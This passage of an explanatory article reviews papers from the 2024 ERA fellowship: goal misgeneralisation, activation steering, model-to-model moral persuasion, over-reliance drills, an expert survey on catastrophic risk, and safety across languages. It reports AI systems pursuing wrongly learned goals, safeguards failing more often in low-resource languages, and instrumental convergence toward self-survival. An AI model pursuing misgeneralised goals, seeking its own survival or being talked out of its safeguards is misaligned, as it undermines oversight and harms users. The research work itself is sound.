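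## What did the 2024 fellows research, and what did they find?

The 28 projects ranged from how a tiny model learns to sort numbers to how much an AI company should pay after an accident. ERA listed them under its three tracks, but they also fall into groups by subject.

| Subject | Fellows and projects |
|---|---|
| How models learn, and how to control them | Abdel Sadek (wrongly learned goals), Urdshals (how small models develop), Pres and Braun (steering models from inside) |
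| Models' values and decisions | Bravansky (values in human preference data), Miller (ethical decisions), Huang (persuasion) |
| Testing and reliability | Hariharan (whether models have trained on test answers), Reed (using code to make models more faithful), Kanepajs (safety across languages), Ivanov (behaviour under evaluation), Kirch (how attacks on models work) |
| AI agents | Ezell (risk assessment), Kuss (governance), Robinson (rationality), Patel (a British crisis response plan) |
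| Legal liability | Proctor, Chancey, McClements |
| Access and physical security | Kembery (who gets access to models), Podar (platforms that host open models), Gerovitch (data-centre security), Ortega (chips that can disable themselves) |
| People and institutions | Field (experts' views), Hunter (over-reliance on AI), Lester (whether safety measures lead people to take more risks), Curtis (AI developers and American defence agencies), Wünn (AI tools for biology in the Global South) |

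Some projects fit easily into one of the four kinds of risk that ERA had suggested to applicants. For example, Abdel Sadek's was about AI escaping human control, and Podar's was mostly about malicious use. Hardly any titles deal directly with a race between developers, although Curtis's project may have touched on it.

The three liability projects could apply to all four. Ben Chancey and Madeline Proctor both studied strict liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes even if nobody can show that the company was careless. Proctor looked at the politics of combining strict liability with larger punitive damages in the United States. Duncan McClements worked on how large punitive damages should be if AI companies had to carry insurance. The subject is difficult because a company that caused a real catastrophe probably could not afford to pay for it.

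ERA's list gives titles but no results. At least eleven later papers came out of the fellowship or continued work a fellow did there, and they show what some of the fellows found.

### Learning the wrong goal

Karim Abdel Sadek studied goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an AI system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error from rewards.

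*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, and this mistake becomes visible only when the cheese is somewhere else.

Suppose each maze is worth at most one point, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner does perfectly in the other 999, so its average is at most 0.001 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it could produce this mouse, which could fail in every maze where the cheese is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this for ordinary training, which tries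 to maximise the average reward.

Their alternative was to train on the mazes where the agent has the most regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score in a maze and the score the agent gets:

regret = best possible expected score − agent's expected score

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is not in the corner. A second program, the adversary, looks for such mazes and puts more of them into training. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a given margin of the lowest possible, its average score on any mixture of mazes from that space is within the same margin of the best possible. The proof does not depend on knowing in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn.

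Real training methods only approximate this ideal, so the team tested several in three simple grid worlds. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% did. The best combination succeeded in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

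That combination used an algorithm to calculate the best possible score in each maze, help that a real developer would lack. The more realistic version estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that maze. In a harder world, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests, one regret-based method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely reached a high score by luck in the mazes that mattered, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary passed over them.

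The approach also needs a correct reward in the rare cases where the two goals lead to different behavior. It is easy to check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but for an agent doing open-ended work, these unusual cases may be the hardest to score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues left that problem to later research. The Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper in 2025, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites it.

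### Looking inside models

Two fellows studied activation steering, a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs.

In the method both fellows tested, contrastive activation addition, researchers take many questions with two answers each, one showing the behaviour they want and one showing the opposite. They record the model's activations for both answers, subtract one from the other and average the differences:

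steering vector = average of (activations with matching answer − activations with opposite answer)

They then add this vector, or a multiple of it, to the activations whenever the model runs.

Itamar Pres's listed project was about steering several behaviours at once, but his paper was on the more basic question of how to tell whether steering has worked. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, to accept changes to its own programming. When they offered to make its tone more formal and gave it a choice between yes and no, it answered yes, but without those choices it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

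Earlier results on steering were in doubt because researchers had mostly measured it with multiple-choice questions. Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the likelihood of longer, free-form answers to 50 open-ended prompts. They paid most attention to cases where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the desired behaviour. A rival steering method made truthful answers more likely and false ones less likely by equal amounts. Contrastive activation addition did worse on some behaviours. When the team used it to make the model short-sighted, it made both far-sighted and short-sighted answers less likely. The team tested only one Llama model, using answers written by GPT-4, which may not resemble what Llama would write itself.

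Joschka Braun investigated why steering fails. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama model on 36 sets of questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering worked on average, but for about a third of the questions it pushed the model away from the intended answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. The team tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly better than the others.

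The geometry of the activations predicted the failures much better. The average difference in activations between matching and opposite answers was representative for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction, but for other behaviours they pointed in many directions and the average represented few of them well. Developers could check this before relying on a steering vector, so it is probably the most useful result of the two papers.

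However, Braun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which Pres and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to free-form answers. The failure rate in ordinary conversation could therefore be quite different from a third. Braun continued the work in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a broader evaluation, cites the paper by Pres and colleagues.

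Einar Urdshals studied a model small enough to follow in detail. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer version of the kind of network behind language models to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. It had two attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier items. At first both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers, but later they divided the numbers between them. The second arrangement was simpler by a measure from singular learning theory, and it appeared even without a standard training penalty thought to encourage simple solutions.

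When the model was trained on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of about 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head counteracted the other's copying. Other researchers had already found heads that do this in GPT-2, a much larger model. That is some reason to think the toy model is informative about larger models, although sorting ten numbers is very different from writing text.

### Persuasion and over-reliance

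Huang and colleagues asked how easily one language model can persuade another to change a moral decision. They gave a model 100 dilemmas in which both options were defensible, recorded its choices, and had a second model argue for the other option over a four-turn conversation. They tested eight models in both roles.

The two most persuadable models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas. Models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. As a check, the team had a strong persuader argue with Haiku about cases that had a clear right answer. Haiku's probability of choosing a given option moved by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.49 in the ambiguous cases.

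That contrast makes the main result less worrying. A model that changes its mind when both options are reasonable may just be responding to an argument, as people do. The team also told models to adopt a particular ethical theory and then gave them a questionnaire on moral values. Only three models answered enough of it to compare. Haiku had been the easiest model to persuade in conversation, but its answers were the steadiest of the three and changed little whichever theory it was told to follow. This suggests that neither test alone measures how firm a model's values are.

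Rosco Hunter and colleagues examined over-reliance on AI, which they defined as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. To detect it, they proposed "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into an AI system's advice and checks whether its staff notice. Many companies already run a similar test by sending employees fake scam emails.

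In one of the paper's examples, a doctor alters an AI system's diagnoses to test medical students. Students who report every mistake pass, and the doctor flags the others as possibly over-reliant. But a student might miss a mistake because they don't know the answer, and by the paper's definition that student is not over-reliant. To interpret the results, an organisation would need to know how well its staff do without AI.

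Hunter and colleagues also discussed the proposal's dangers at length. A false diagnosis could reach a patient, and employees who expect tricks may become anxious or stop trusting good advice. Hunter's team wanted investigators to correct any harm and debrief staff afterwards, and to keep drills for the riskiest work, such as nuclear command, inside a training environment. The paper describes a procedure but does not report a trial, so whether drills reduce over-reliance is still unknown.

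### What AI experts believe

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts to learn why they disagree so much about catastrophic risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. He found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own.

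About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. So at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent if they thought the risks were real but smaller than others claim.

Field also found that many experts did not know basic ideas from AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

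Field suggested that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research more than they disagree with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also have led to the knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave each participant one of four short readings, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This result doesn't support his explanation, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

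The comparison between professions is even less certain. Judging by the published percentages and averages, the survey had only seven or eight AI safety researchers. Most of the AI safety researchers Field contacted were from the ERA fellowship, so their answers reflect his colleagues that summer more than the profession. Field also warned that rapid progress can make surveys out of date within a few years, a warning that now applies to his own survey.

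### Safeguards, access and incidents

Arturs Kanepajs studied whether AI models are equally safe in every language. Kanepajs and colleagues gave five leading models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the European Union's 24 official languages, about 24,000 requests in all. In two of the five models, safeguards failed more often in languages with less text online. The team found no evidence that models refused harmless requests more often in those languages.

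Kanepajs and colleagues used automatic translation, which caused some errors. When they checked 19 harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation. The models are now more than two years old, but the main tests cost only about $135, so developers could easily repeat them on newer ones. The researchers wanted the EU to make developers of the most powerful models report the models' abilities in the EU's official languages and their safety in all languages.

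Edward Kembery asked who should be able to do what with an AI model. A company can let people chat with a model, let them retrain it through a controlled service, or publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) argued that companies decided on access case by case and with little evidence. They wanted each company to test what a model can do under each kind of access, assess the different groups of users, and say in advance when it would grant or withdraw access.

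Published weights need the most caution because a company cannot take them back. But Kembery and Reed also saw drawbacks to being too strict, since safety researchers need access and tight control leaves power with a few companies. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, extended the argument to governments and international bodies, partly because companies may lack the incentive to decide responsibly.

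Both papers are stronger on procedure than on where to set limits. Kembery and Reed included a grid that rates each kind of access for each group of users, but the ratings are hypothetical. Replacing them with real ratings would require evidence that, according to both papers, is missing.

Carson Ezell later co-wrote *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which recommended that developers keep the information investigators would need after an AI agent causes harm, including logs of what the agent did and details of the tools it used.

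### When the papers were finished

None of the eleven papers dates from the fellowship's eight weeks, which ended on 23 August 2024.

| Paper | Date | Connection with the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Kanepajs and colleagues | September 2024 | Done as part of it |
| Hunter and colleagues | September 2024 | Partly done as part of it |
| Pres and colleagues | October 2024 | Credits ERA's support |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2024 | Done as part of it |
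| Kembery and Reed | November 2024 | Credits ERA's support |
| Kembery and colleagues | December 2024 | Credits ERA's support |
| Urdshals and Urdshals | January 2025 | ERA supported the first stages, another fund the later ones |
| Field | February 2025 | Credits ERA's funding |
| Braun and colleagues | May 2025 | Continues his listed project |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | July 2025 | Credits ERA for part of his support |
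| Ezell and colleagues | August 2025 | Close to his listed project |

The September papers were probably nearly complete when the summer ended, though Kanepajs and colleagues were still consulting a website for theirs on 11 September. Most of the 2024 papers are policy proposals or fairly small experiments. The goal misgeneralisation paper, which has seven authors and includes proofs and three test environments, came out almost eleven months after the fellowship.

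Two fellows also published on subjects other than their listed projects. Vladimir Ivanov worked on languages with Kanepajs, and Tom Reed, who had come to study the faithfulness of language models, wrote with Kembery about access. ERA had hoped that bringing fellows together would lead to collaboration, and it probably did in these two cases.
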